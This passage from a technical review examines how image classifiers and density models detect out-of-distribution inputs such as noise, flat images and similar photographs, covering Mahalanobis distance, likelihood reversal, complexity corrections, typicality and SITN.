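GRAM accepts 0.44% of all synthetic images at the 95% threshold. Even if all the accepted images were of one type, they would make up only 11% of it, so GRAM rejects at least 89% of every type of noise on average. On a small ConvNeXt trained on almonds, it accepts none of the synthetic images. These low acceptance rates also suggest that the images with shuffled colour channels include few or no unaltered photographs, because GRAM should have accepted most of those.

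At the 99% threshold, the softmax score accepts at least 44% of the noise images. It accepts 79.7% of all synthetic images, and the 16 types that are not noise make up only 64% of the set, so at least 15.7 percentage points must come from noise. For energy, the minimum is 14%. At the 95% threshold, softmax accepts 62.4% of the synthetic images, which could in principle all be stripes, shapes and flat colours.

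### The order between noise and similar inputs

Neither study reports the AUROC of noise over similar inputs. Acceptance rates at a shared threshold still limit what it can be. If a detector accepts a share $a_S$ of similar images and $a_N$ of noise, every rejected noise image scores above every accepted similar image, and the reverse also holds. Therefore

$$(1-a_N)\,a_S \;\le\; A_{N>S} \;\le\; 1 - a_N(1-a_S)$$

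On the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, the softmax score accepts 64.7% of the NINCO photographs and no Rademacher noise, so the AUROC of noise over photographs is at least 0.647. This agrees with the intended order. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC is at most 0.658, so noise could tend to score either above or below the photographs.

For the best detector, the vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, the limits are 0.275 and 1. When a detector rejects most of both classes, its acceptance rates at this threshold reveal little about their order. The same calculation can't be done with the ICONIC-444 averages because it needs both acceptance rates from the same network.

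### Why softmax does well on ImageNet noise but badly on ICONIC-444

The contrast is real but smaller than the headline numbers suggest. On ImageNet, the softmax score rejects Gaussian and Rademacher noise on most of the networks discussed here, with BiT a clear exception. The ImageNet results also use the 95% threshold, whereas the evidence that softmax accepts a lot of noise on ICONIC-444 comes from the stricter 99% threshold. Neither study tested the same noise on both kinds of network with a common threshold.

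Training on varied photographs may explain part of the remaining difference. The main ICONIC-444 networks were trained only on food against a blue background. When Krumpl and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt on almonds starting from ImageNet weights, the softmax AUROC rose from 0.611 to 0.939 on synthetic images and from 0.731 to 0.877 on other foods, so synthetic images became easier to detect than other foods. But pretraining was not always sufficient, since a larger vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached only 0.690 on synthetic images, below its 0.789 on other foods.

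CLIP allows a more direct comparison because the network stays the same while the task changes. One CLIP-based score applies a softmax to the similarities between an image and the names of the known classes. On ImageNet, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this score failed only one of the 17 synthetic tests with a base-size CLIP model. On almonds, with a CLIP model of the same size, its AUROC on synthetic images was 0.096, so synthetic images nearly always received more confident scores than real almonds. CLIP identified the almond classes correctly only 34.7% of the time, even with tuned descriptions, so the known images probably received high uncertainty scores. Low accuracy cannot explain the failures of ICONIC-444's own classifiers, which are about 95% accurate.

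The number of classes may matter too, though this is conjecture. Suppose the largest logit exceeds each of the others by 5. With seven classes, as in the almond task, the softmax probability is $1/(1+6e^{-5})$, or about 0.96. With 1,000 classes, it is about 0.13. Bitterwolf and colleagues report a 95% threshold at a confidence of 0.38 for two ImageNet networks, so both would reject an image scoring 0.13. Krumpl and colleagues found that detection improved overall on tasks with more classes, but those tasks also differ in their foods and amount of training data, and nobody has measured the logit gaps on noise for the two benchmarks.

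A related difference is that feature-based methods lead on ICONIC-444, while methods that modify the network's activations, such as ReAct, lead on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues propose that photographs from one machine vary little, so they may produce compact clusters that distances describe well. They measured the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them as 3.67 for food and 1.31 for ImageNet. However, they compared a ResNet18 with a larger ResNet50, so the network changed along with the data. Their ImageNet results also come from the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, which contains no noise. The hypothesis may explain the rankings on photographs, but it has yet to be tested on noise.

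## Why classifiers can be confident on noise and on similar inputs

A wheat classifier can label both random pixels and rye as wheat with high confidence, but for different reasons. Training does not constrain the network's output for random pixels, so that output is a by-product of what the network learned about wheat. Rye resembles wheat, and the network may not have learned any features that distinguish them.

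### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues' theorem about scaled-up inputs follows from how ReLU networks compute. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a linear function plus a constant. A network has finitely many on-off patterns, and each covers a convex region of the input space, which a straight line can enter only once.

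Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves along a straight line, crosses a finite number of borders, and eventually stays in one region for good. From there on, the gap between two logits is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = b\,\alpha + a$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Unless $b$ happens to be zero, the gap grows without limit. With two classes, a gap of $g$ gives the leading class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-g})$. A gap of 1 gives 0.731. If $a$ is zero, an input ten times as far out has a gap of 10 and a probability of 0.99995, although it contains no new evidence for the class.

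Dividing the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, only moves the effect farther out. With a constant of 1,000, an input has to be 1,000 times as far away to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues prove that a network avoids the problem if its logits are sums of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples, because all classes then become about equally probable far from the data.

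### Why scaling does not explain valid noise

Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be from the origin, and noise within that range is not especially far out. Suppose normalisation subtracts 0.5 from each pixel value and divides by 0.25, and photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25 around a mean of 0.5. A 32 by 32 colour photograph then has a vector length of $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. Uniform noise has a length of about 64, only 15% more, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a length of about 11.

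Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by increasing factors until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. Valid images can therefore produce the same error, but clipping changes the images a lot. For example, multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the values to 1, which makes the image mostly white.

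Confidence on noise within the valid range varied between networks. Using smoothed noise stretched to the full range, Hein and colleagues found an average top probability of 0.46 for the digit network and 0.83 for the CIFAR-10 network. The theorem applies to both, so it cannot explain the difference. Networks that the theorem doesn't cover can also fail. It doesn't cover vision transformers, which use other operations besides ReLU, yet in the ImageNet tests one transformer's softmax score was too high to flag many permuted photographs.

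A more likely explanation is that the network's filters respond to noise in some fixed way, and nothing in training ensures that these responses favour all classes equally. This is consistent with another experiment, in which Hein and colleagues started from noise images and changed each pixel value by at most 0.3 in whatever direction raised the network's confidence. The average top probability rose to 1.000 on all four data sets, though the changed images still didn't look like anything in the training data. Regions of high confidence therefore lie close to noise images, well inside the valid range of pixel values. Whether a particular method of generating noise produces images in these regions depends on the network, which may be why results vary so much between methods.

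### What training leaves out

Similar inputs can be hard to detect because a classifier is trained only to separate the known classes and may not learn the features that distinguish those classes from new ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) to about 95% accuracy, then used dogs as OOD inputs. Dogs share most of the features that separate cats from vehicles. The training task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's internal representations of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

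If two images have the same features, they also have the same logits and every other score computed from those features, so switching from the Mahalanobis distance to softmax or energy cannot separate them. The features of an OOD class can overlap with those of a known class even when the two look different to people. When Li and colleagues trained a small network only on cars and trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks with about the same range of confidence as it had for real trucks.

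To estimate how much of the detection error comes from the features, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates ID from OOD images using the network's final features. Unlike a real detector, the oracle learns from examples of both. They call one minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still over 5% for their largest network, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. The best ordinary detector did considerably worse than the oracle, so most of the detector's error came from how it used the features.

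"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a linear oracle can miss classes that a curved boundary would separate, and the Mahalanobis distance has curved boundaries. The oracle also used only the last layer before the logits, and earlier layers may retain information that this layer has lost. The result is still good evidence that better scoring alone won't solve the problem, since the oracle had an advantage that no deployed detector has.

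Li and colleagues also found that logit-based detectors performed at about chance on the "striped" class of Textures. Some images in that class contain zebras, which may explain part of this result, but the dog experiment has no such contamination.

### The geometry of Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation from a class mean by the usual spread in that direction. Suppose a network has only two features, and the features of one class vary independently around their mean, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The covariance matrix is

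$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

An input that deviates by 3 in the first feature has a squared distance of $9/4 = 2.25$, while one that deviates by 1.5 in the second has a squared distance of $2.25/0.25 = 9$. If the class follows a Gaussian distribution, 95% of its members have a squared distance below 5.99. A detector with that threshold accepts the first input and rejects the second, even though the second is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance.

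Now suppose a noise image has features that deviate by 0.4 and 0.1. Its score is $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$, which is lower than the scores of about 96% of the class's real members, so the detector rates the noise as more typical of the class than almost all of them. The score depends on the pixels only through these features.

The score depends on the estimated covariance as much as on the input's position. The usual method fits one covariance matrix to all classes. If a second, equally large class has variances of 4 and 3.75, the shared variance in the second feature is 2. The score of the input that deviates by 1.5 in that feature then drops from 9 to 1.125, which is below the ID average of 2, so the detector would now accept it.

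*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that this kind of mismatch is common in real networks. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths of the feature vectors vary much more, both within and between classes, than Gaussians with a shared covariance would allow. Inputs with short feature vectors tend to get low uncertainty scores whether they are ID or OOD. The effect appears to be causal, because lengthening the feature vectors of OOD images made the images easier to detect, and shortening the vectors made the images harder to detect.

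This can explain why many detectors accept black images. An image with little variation often produces small activations. In the extreme case, where all features are zero, the score is

$$u_{\text{Maha}} = \min_c\, \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

For comparison, the average squared distance of the training images from their own class means equals the number of features, which is 1,024 for this SwinV2. If any class mean is close enough to zero on this scale, the detector accepts the blank image. This explanation is less certain for noise with independent pixels, because its sharp contrasts may produce either small or large activations.

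Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert}$$

A short vector then no longer gets a low score just for being short, but it still gets one if it points in the same direction as a known class. This change lowered false positive rates consistently across 44 ImageNet networks, and Müller and Hein report that it also improved noise detection. On the NINCO photographs, a large ConvNeXt reached an FPR95 of 18.4%. The change requires no retraining, but it cannot recover features that the network never learned.

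They attribute the improvement to a better fit to the Gaussian model, but a better fit doesn't always improve detection. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which gives every direction the same weight. The model's fit to the ImageNet features steadily worsened, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily rose. In the two-feature example, using the identity matrix would swap the scores of the first two inputs, making them 9 and 2.25. Which matrix works better depends on the directions in which the OOD inputs deviate, and these can't be determined from ID data.

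### Feature collapse and spectral normalisation

When a network maps OOD inputs to the same region of feature space as ID inputs, researchers call it feature collapse. The overlap between dogs and cats is one example, and noise that lands near a class mean is another. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, try to prevent it by making feature distances follow input distances:

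$$K_L\, d_I(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d_F\bigl(\phi(x_1), \phi(x_2)\bigr) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1, x_2)$$

Here $d_I$ measures distance between inputs and $d_F$ between features. The lower bound stops the network from mapping very different inputs to almost the same features, and the upper bound stops tiny input changes from causing large feature changes.

The DDU method combines spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer $g$ can stretch differences by at most a factor $c$ below 1, the sum $x + g(x)$ keeps every distance between $1-c$ and $1+c$ times its original size. With $c = 0.5$, no distance shrinks by more than half in one block, but over ten blocks the guaranteed minimum falls to about a thousandth of the original distance. This minimum also cannot hold for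 every pair of images, because a continuous function from 3,072 pixel values to a few hundred features must map some different images to the same point.

After training, DDU fits a Gaussian with its own covariance to the features of each class and treats low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. For a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, using this density instead of softmax entropy raised the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.913 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.944 to 0.979 on house numbers. On ImageNet-O, the AUROC rose from 0.514 to 0.713 for a ResNet-50 but only from 0.507 to 0.543 for VGG-16, which has no residual connections or spectral normalisation. This suggests that the constraints matter, although the two architectures differ in other ways too.

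The separate covariances also helped. A shared matrix did better only on house numbers, and considerably worse on the other OOD sets.

These tests did not include pure noise, where the argument for DDU is weaker than it may seem. Preserving input distances keeps noise away from the training data only if the noise was already far away. Weak grey noise and rye are not far away in pixel distance, so a lower bound on feature distance guarantees little separation for either. DDU's gains are smaller on similar images than on house numbers.

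### Features from several layers

Early layers of a network respond more to colour and texture, and later layers respond more to differences between classes. A detector that uses both may pick up a strange texture that the last layer has discarded. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with all three kinds of input. The similar images came from 50 CIFAR-100 classes chosen to have no close counterpart in CIFAR-10, and the noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, clipped to the valid range.

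The detector takes features from the second and fourth stages of a ResNet-18, normalises their length and computes the Mahalanobis distance. A small additional network, the calibration head, combines this distance with two other measures of uncertainty: the similarity to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the softmax output. The first version also used CenterLoss, an extra training term that pulls the features of each class towards a common centre. The table gives the AUROC for each type of OOD input.

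| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer, no normalisation | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 |
| First version, with CenterLoss | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 |
| First version, fourth stage only | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.986 |
| First version, calibrated on noise only | 0.922 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
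| Final version, without CenterLoss | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 |

The final version had the highest AUROC on all three, far above the plain Mahalanobis distance. But several things changed at once, including the network. The simple detectors in the first three rows used a network with 87.1% accuracy, while the final version's network reached 93.1%, so part of the gap may come from a better classifier.

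Adding the second stage raised the AUROC on house numbers and noise but left it practically unchanged on the CIFAR-100 classes. This would be expected if early layers mainly contribute texture. But the evidence is weak because each of these variants was trained only once. Over five runs of the first version, the standard deviation was 0.013 on house numbers and 0.021 on noise, about as large as the differences between the variants.

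The perfect result on noise is weak evidence about noise in general, because Ray trained the calibration head on 2,000 images from the same Gaussian recipe. Ray also trained it on 5,000 house numbers from a separate part of the test set, so only the CIFAR-100 classes were an entirely new kind of input. Ray argues that calibration needs realistic images such as house numbers, but leaving them out slightly raised the AUROC on house numbers, from 0.916 to 0.922.

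Removing CenterLoss improved all three results. Ray suggests that tight clusters distort the covariance and leave less room between the classes for OOD inputs to be distinguishable. The final version was run only once, so this finding needs replication, but it is consistent with the point that features that help classification can make detection worse.

### Training on noise

Another remedy is to include OOD examples in training and penalise confident predictions on them. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with smoothed noise and penalised the network's highest log probability on those images, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC on new noise images generated the same way rose from 0.827 to 1.000, with no loss of accuracy.

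Several results suggest that the network merely learns to recognise this one kind of noise. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 images went from 0.856 to 0.850, so the training did not improve detection of similar inputs. It also failed on images close to the noise itself. When Hein and colleagues again changed the noise images slightly to raise confidence, the average top probability was 0.985 and the AUROC was only 0.032. As described earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues found that their classifier memorised the statistics of noise-distorted images.

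Training on noise raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.850 to 0.978, so the objection is not entirely right. Perhaps the training helped because smoothed noise and blurry close-ups of digits both consist of soft patches of colour. Hendrycks and colleagues used distorted photographs instead of smoothed noise, which may be why they found no such benefit.

Hein and colleagues also trained a version on worst-case noise, changing each noise image to maximise the network's confidence before every training step. This fixed the failure near noise, with an AUROC of 0.999 on changed noise images, but the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was still only 0.852. Training more thoroughly on noise does not teach a network to distinguish similar objects, such as a leopard and a cat.

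### Training on other photographs

Training on noise did not help with similar photographs, but photographs work better as outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to be uncertain about a large, varied collection of small web images. Although these outliers were natural images, the AUROC rose from 0.947 to 0.996 on Gaussian noise and from 0.799 to 0.998 on Rademacher noise.

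The choice of outlier photographs matters. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when the outliers came only from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Focusing on the most difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest inputs but made noise slightly harder to detect, so the best outliers for detecting similar inputs may not be the best for detecting noise.

Li and colleagues show that training on example outliers may not help a classifier reject inputs similar to its known classes. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and added a third class, "unseen", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, a wheat classifier trained with glass and stones as outliers could fail on rye. Photographs of barley or other cereals would be better outliers.

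Outlier training can also lower accuracy on known classes when their appearance changes, as in blurred or noisy photographs. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, it improved detection on most OOD sets, but accuracy on these altered images fell by more than 10%. A sorting machine trained this way could make more mistakes on wheat when its lens is dusty.

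## Generative models and the likelihood of noise

A classifier's training puts no limit on its confidence in noise. A density model seems to avoid this problem. It learns from unlabelled images and assigns every possible image $x$ a density $p_\theta(x)$. Training raises the density of the training images, and since the total probability is always one, the density has to be low across most other images. The natural uncertainty score is the negative log-likelihood, here in bits per pixel value:

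$$u_{\text{NLL}}(x) = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p_\theta(x)$$

A 32 by 32 colour image has $d = 3072$ values. A score of 3 means that an ideal compression program based on the model would need about 3 bits per value, compared with 8 in an uncompressed file.

Several kinds of model provide such a density. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the previous ones, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) gives a lower bound on the likelihood. A normalising flow such as Glow converts the image $x$ by reversible steps into a vector $z = f(x)$ that should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The log-likelihood of $x$ is the Gaussian log-density of $z$ plus a term for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

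### The likelihood reversal

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images.

| Input | Score (bits per value) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
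| Flat grey image | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 |

Noise gets by far the highest uncertainty, as intended, but house numbers and the grey image get lower uncertainty than the in-distribution images. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between house numbers and test images adds up to about 3,300 bits over a whole image.

PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not remove it. However, a model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, as it should. According to *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023), image complexity strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models too.

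### Why noise scores high and flat images score low

For test images from any distribution $Q$, the average score in bits is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\bigl[-\log_2 p_\theta(x)\bigr] = H(Q) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,p_\theta)$$

Here $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the images, and the second term measures how badly the model fits them. The second term is never negative, so the average score cannot fall below the entropy. Uniform 8-bit noise has an entropy of 8 bits per value, so every density model must give it an average score of at least 8. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports that a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 scored 8.22 on uniform noise and 2.21 on CIFAR-10 test images. Any model that compresses photographs reasonably well will therefore detect this noise, even if it has not learned what the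 photographs show.

The same bound covers weak grey noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which has an entropy of about 5.7 bits per value. The bound is much less restrictive for some other types of noise, because Rademacher noise has only 1 bit per value and smoothed noise can have much less. Serrà and colleagues averaged uniform noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, with the 32-pixel block leaving a single flat colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew.

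Flat images have almost no entropy, so only the second term could give them a high score. But a model that has learned that neighbouring pixels are usually similar will predict a flat image very well, even if its training data contained no flat images.

Even a perfect model of the ID distribution $P$ gives images from an OOD distribution $Q$ a higher average log-likelihood than ID images whenever $H(P)$ exceeds $H(Q) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,P)$. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) bases its correction on this decomposition into entropy and KL divergence.

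Nalisnick and colleagues had proposed a related explanation based on variance. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10, but their variance is 11% to 21% smaller, depending on the colour channel. An approximation for a simplified Glow predicts that the smaller variance makes them more likely, and reducing the variance by moving pixel values towards mid-grey did raise the likelihood. But variance cannot be the whole explanation, since weak grey noise has a very small variance and still can't average below 5.7 bits.

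Serrà and colleagues measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. Across 12 data sets, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10. The flat and noise images at the two extremes of complexity probably strengthen this correlation. But file size alone also detected house numbers about as badly as Glow did, with an AUROC of 0.077 compared with Glow's 0.083.

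Better density models may not solve the problem. Li and colleagues argue that likelihood, like the classifier-based detectors they criticised, measures the wrong thing. In their one-dimensional example, ID values follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and OOD values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density assigns low likelihood to values far below 0, although OOD values rarely occur there, and its AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 gives larger values higher OOD scores, which raises the AUROC to 0.921.

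### Subtracting the compressed length

Serrà and colleagues correct the score by subtracting the compressed length $L(x)$, also in bits per value:

$$S(x) = u_{\text{NLL}}(x) - L(x)$$

An image counts as in-distribution if the trained model predicts it much better than a general-purpose compressor does. This test is a form of the likelihood ratio that gives optimal detection, with the compressor used in place of the unknown OOD distribution.

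A flat image contains three colour values, or 24 bits, so an ideal compressor needs about 0.01 bits per value. Nothing can compress uniform noise below 8 bits on average. With the PixelCNN++ scores, and assuming 4 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph, the calculation is:

| Image | Model's score | Compressed length | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 2.21 | 4.00 (assumed) | −1.79 |
| Flat colour | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
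| Uniform noise | 8.22 | 8.00 | 0.22 |

Both synthetic images now score well above the photograph, but their scores are nearly equal. With the Glow scores from Nalisnick and colleagues, $S$ would be about 0.58 for the flat image and 7.77 for noise. The correction therefore doesn't guarantee that noise scores highest.

The next table gives AUROCs for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided score is the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the ID average. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

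| OOD set | Likelihood | Two-sided | Corrected score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| Uniform noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction removes the reversal and improves every result that was not already perfect. The gain on CIFAR-100 is smaller than it looks, because Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the model's training images. Measured the same way, ordinary CIFAR-10 test images had an AUROC of 0.618. With PixelCNN++, the corrected AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 0.535.

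The choice of compressor matters too. On house numbers, the corrected Glow score was 0.787 with PNG and 0.974 with JPEG2000. For a Glow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the score was 0.493 with JPEG2000 and 0.997 with FLIF, a newer format.

### Typicality

The two-sided score has its own justification: the most probable point of a distribution can be one that the distribution practically never produces. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has the log-density

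$$\log p(z) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}$$

The density of a 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian is highest at $z = 0$. In a random sample, each squared coordinate averages 1, so $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is about 3,072, and the log-density is about 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) below the maximum. The density at zero is therefore about $10^{667}$ times that of a typical sample.

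Yet samples almost never fall near zero, because the region around it has so little volume. Nearly all of them lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from zero. The chance of a sample falling within half that distance is below $10^{-424}$. Information theorists call the region that contains nearly all samples the typical set.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that flat images and house numbers are like the point at zero, with a high density but outside the typical set. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their test computes

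$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(x_m) - \hat H\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. It rejects the batch if $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold set by resampling held-out ID images.

By the first Glow model's averages, house numbers are 1.0 bits per value from the training average, the grey image is 2.8 away and noise is 12.4 away. The test can therefore reject flat images for being too likely and noise for being too unlikely. In the 2019 experiments on a CIFAR-10 model, it rejected 42% of house-number pairs and every batch of ten house numbers, but only 1% of ID batches. A system that receives unusual images one at a time cannot group them into such batches.

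The typicality test is much weaker on structurally similar inputs, whose likelihoods overlap with those of ID images. Even when CIFAR-100 images were tested in batches of 150, it rejected only about 20% of the batches. For a Glow model trained on CelebA, CIFAR-10 images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could reliably reject the CIFAR-10 images and accept the faces.

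### Testing the latent noise

Typicality reduces everything the model computes about an image to one number. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes likelihood corrections in general for relying on one or a few such numbers. A flow also provides the whole vector $z$, and *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses it to test single images. If an image is in-distribution and the flow is accurate, the 3,072 coordinates of $z$ should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian.

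Their method, SITN, checks this with two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted coordinates with a Gaussian distribution and detects a wrong mean, spread or shape. The second statistic, the standard deviation of the power spectrum divided by its mean, detects spatial patterns. It should be about 1 for independent Gaussian values and is higher when patterns repeat. SITN converts each statistic to a percentile among held-out ID images and uses the larger percentile.

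The tests can identify atypical vectors that Gaussian density alone cannot. The all-zero vector has the highest possible Gaussian density but fails the Anderson–Darling test. Sorting 3,072 Gaussian values leaves their density and Anderson–Darling statistic unchanged but makes their power spectrum very uneven.

Bomatter and colleagues compared several scores using the same kind of flow. The complexity score in this table uses PNG.

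| Trained on | OOD set | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

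SITN is the only score above 0.65 on all six pairs, but its 0.671 on faces is still weak. It also gives some ID images very high scores because the flow fails to turn their large flat backgrounds into Gaussian noise, leaving them visible in $z$.

These experiments included no pure-noise images, so it is unclear whether SITN would reject the one kind of OOD input that likelihood detects easily. Pixels in uniform noise are independent, and if the flow preserved that independence, only the Anderson–Darling statistic could detect the noise.

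### Adding noise by degrees

Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to house numbers and raised its standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.02. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the AUROC of the likelihood score rose steadily and approached 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01, so noise too weak to hide the digit can reverse the likelihood ranking. The entropy bound helps explain this threshold. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an entropy of about 3.4 bits per value, close to the score of an ordinary CIFAR-10 image under Glow.

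Bomatter and colleagues tested whether detectors can tell corrupted versions of ID images from clean ones. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, their OOD data was CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption. They pooled the severity levels, so the AUROCs below don't show how noisy an image must be for each detector to flag it.

| Corruption | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
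|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Lower contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Adding noise to images lowers their likelihood, while blurring them or reducing their contrast raises it. SITN has the best average but does worse than likelihood on added noise. The altered images still show the original classes, so the results measure sensitivity to changed appearance, and in many benchmarks the correct response would be to accept them.

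### Which corrections work in both directions

A score that corrects a known reversal can cause one in the opposite direction, so a fair test also swaps the ID and OOD sets. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) ask that a correction never do worse than plain likelihood. They tested one method that compares likelihoods computed from different layers of a VAE. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and house numbers as the OOD set, it raised the AUROC from 0.249 to 0.942, but with the sets swapped, it lowered the AUROC from 0.999 to 0.347.

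The evidence on the complexity correction is mixed. In the VAE tests, it improved detection of house numbers and kept an AUROC of 0.993 after the swap. But in the flow tests by Bomatter and colleagues, it made three results considerably worse and failed on both OOD sets for the CelebA model. A good result on CIFAR-10 and house numbers therefore doesn't show that the correction will work for other models or data sets.

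*Resultant* itself makes two changes to a VAE's likelihood. It replaces the standard Gaussian assumed for the latent values with a distribution fitted to the training images. It also adds a complexity term that counts against images either simpler or more complex than the average ID image. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, this gave the following AUROCs:

| OOD set | Likelihood | *Resultant* |
|---|---|---|
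| House numbers | 0.249 | 0.945 |
| Flat images | 0.0001 | 0.801 |
| Random images | 0.718 | 0.993 |
| CelebA | 0.572 | 0.712 |
| Traffic signs | 0.395 | 0.530 |

This correction has some of the broadest support among those tested on noise, flat images and photographs, since it also kept an AUROC of 0.999 when house numbers were the ID set, but it remains close to chance on traffic signs. The plain likelihood's AUROC of 0.718 on random images is surprising, because the entropy bound should make uniform noise easy to detect. Either the VAE fitted CIFAR-10 poorly or the images were less random than 8-bit uniform noise.

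Kim and Yoon instead add noise to every test image before computing its likelihood with a flow model. A separate pretrained network compares the image with the training images, and the less similar they are, the more noise the method adds. This moved the likelihoods towards the expected order on all ten pairs of data sets they tested. But the method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that version, the flow measures only the amount of noise, which the pretrained network sets, so the detection comes from that network's features and not from the flow.

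## Ensembles, Gaussian processes and other epistemic-uncertainty methods

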